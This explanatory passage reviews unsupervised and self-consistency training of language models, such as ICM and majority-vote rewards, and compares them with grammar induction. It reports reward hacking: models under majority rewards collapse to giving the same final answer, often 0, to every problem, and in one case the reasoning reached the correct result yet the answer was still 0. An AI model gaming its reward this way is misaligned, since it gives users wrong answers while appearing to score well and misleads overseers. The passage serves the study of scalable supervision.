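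| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a math solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is an answer true? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human annotators' labels) |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The last task comes closest to the problem of supervising a more capable system, because human annotators were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used the method in training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. When another Anthropic model scored this assistant and one trained with human labels, the two matched on average, with the first doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

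Wrong labels can still score higher on the objective than correct ones. If every example has the same label, each label is easy to predict from the others. On the third task, the search almost always ended with identical labels unless it enforced a rule that A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. Stratos's tagger needed a similar safeguard against giving every word the same tag.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They paired poems so that only one in each pair mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because the model had no reason to connect a poem's quality with the sun. Labels based on the sun could also be very consistent, so consistency alone does not identify the standard people have in mind.

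### Rewarding the most common answer

Another approach trains the model on its own majority answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, sampled 32 solutions to each math problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They treated the most common final answer as correct and rewarded every solution that reached it, using reinforcement learning to make such solutions more probable.

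At first, accuracy on other math tests rose about as fast as when training used the correct answers. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. This resembles Elworthy's early-maximum pattern, though the fall is much steeper. After the collapse, the model gave nearly the same final answer to every problem.

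Apart from a small penalty for moving away from the original model, this behavior is optimal under the reward. If all 32 solutions give the same answer, all of them get full reward, whether the answer is right or wrong. A model that always answered 0 would therefore score as well as one that solved every problem every time. It would score higher than a model that always solves 60% of the problems and, on each of the others, gives its most common answer half the time. That model's average reward would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, compared with 1 for always answering 0.

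*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of this. After 846 steps of training on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to a question about a sugar solution and another about a spinning wheel. Its written reasoning had reached the correct result both times, but all the samples had the same final answer, 0, and received full reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyzed the process for a single problem. If the majority answer has probability p, fully optimizing one update changes it to

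p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its previous version. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40%, the right one at 35% and a third at 25%, and e^(1/β) is 2. The wrong answer rises to 57% after one update and 96% after five, by which point the right answer has fallen to 3%. Real updates go only part of the way, but the direction is the same.

He and colleagues also compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence. Accuracy eventually fell with all of them, and the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which favors short answers. At 0.9 per word, a ten-word answer scores 0.35 and a fifty-word answer scores 0.005. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the words, and the model learned to lower that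 average by producing repetitive text.

During the collapse, the majority reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. The pattern was less clear in Chen and colleagues' experiment with neural PCFGs, because likelihood was only weakly related to accuracy late in training.

### Why wrong majorities can still help

The formula for a single problem can't explain the early gains, because under it a wrong majority answer stays wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes the gains to all problems sharing the same parameters. In typical batches, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update made correct answers more probable on 82% of them.

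If 100 wrong labels each push the parameters in an unrelated direction, their combined push is only about ten times that of one label, rather than the hundred times it would be if they all pushed in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues found that the majority's errors were almost unrelated to one another in all five models they tested. The correct labels shared a direction, so they dominated the update. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards did not change the update's direction, but reversing the same share by a rule based on solution length did.

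EM's mistakes in grammar induction were shared errors, such as the retagging of nouns as adjectives in Liang and Klein's HMM. Answering 0 to every problem is a more extreme shared error. Wilson and colleagues' result may therefore explain why majority rewards work early on, but it doesn't imply that they will keep working. In their experiments, training with correct answers still ended ahead of training with majority rewards.

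### Outside information as a repair

As in Merialdo's experiments, a few labels can show when to stop training. Using just 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems with answers, Shafayat and colleagues found a stopping point close to peak performance on all the other tests.

Some of their other repairs needed no correct answers. When they collected the original model's majority answers once and used them as fixed labels, training remained stable and reached similar accuracy. With fixed labels, a model can no longer get full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. Training on only the one-third of problems with the clearest majorities also delayed the collapse, much as shorter sentences helped the DMV.

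*Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards a model when its answers to a question agree with its answers to a rephrased version. This kept the accuracy of the majority answers stable, while ordinary majority rewards made it decline. The method resembles requiring models of two languages to agree, and it has a similar weakness, because a model that answers 0 to both versions still gets the reward.

Labels from an easier task can help too. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe to tell which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious computer commands. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, while no unsupervised method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored only 0.67. Combining easy labels with unsupervised training reduced some failures but did not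 reliably prevent them.

He and colleagues consider external checks more promising for long training runs. Tests can check code, and a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, without depending on the model's confidence. These checks provide information that the learner's own objective lacks, as did the rules that Naseem and colleagues gave their parser. Many questions that people find hard to judge have no such check.

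### Differences from grammar induction

The biggest difference is the starting point. An HMM with random parameters contains no information about nouns, while a pretrained language model may already represent whether a solution is correct. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods such as ICM succeed when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well. Pretrained models are therefore more comparable to taggers that started with tagged text or a good dictionary, which often improved briefly before getting worse. The starting model also matters for majority rewards and similar methods. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got worse from the start under every unsupervised method, while stronger models improved first.

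Truth also depends less on convention than a tagset does. About half of the DMV's apparent errors might reflect disputes about which word is the head, but an answer of 0 for the amount of sugar is wrong under any convention. The correct label is less certain for helpfulness and harmlessness, where Wen and colleagues used the majority vote of four people.

Small HMMs and PCFGs also make plainly false assumptions about language, and large neural networks avoid many of them. This removes one source of error, but a more flexible model does not necessarily use the intended structure. For example, Kim and colleagues' compound PCFG produced much worse trees once it could use all the preceding words. For majority rewards, the flaw is in the objective, so a more flexible network does not remove it.

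Grammar induction is safer in one respect than training with a majority reward. An HMM is trained to predict real text, and giving every word the same tag usually makes its predictions worse. A majority reward depends only on the model's own answers, so it does not penalize giving the same answer everywhere.

Evidence that a particular method will fail on language models has to come from experiments on language models, such as those of Farquhar, Shafayat and their colleagues, not from the grammar experiments. Grammar induction does offer a useful test for the newer methods, which is to start from a correct solution and see whether further training moves the model away from it. For a majority reward, this could mean training a model on correct answers first and then continuing with only the majority reward.

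That test requires correct answers, at least for some similar task. Canavan and colleagues warn that when people can't provide any, an unsupervised method may fail without anyone noticing. Elworthy and Gillenwater had already looked for a way to judge their models from unlabelled text, and neither found a reliable one.
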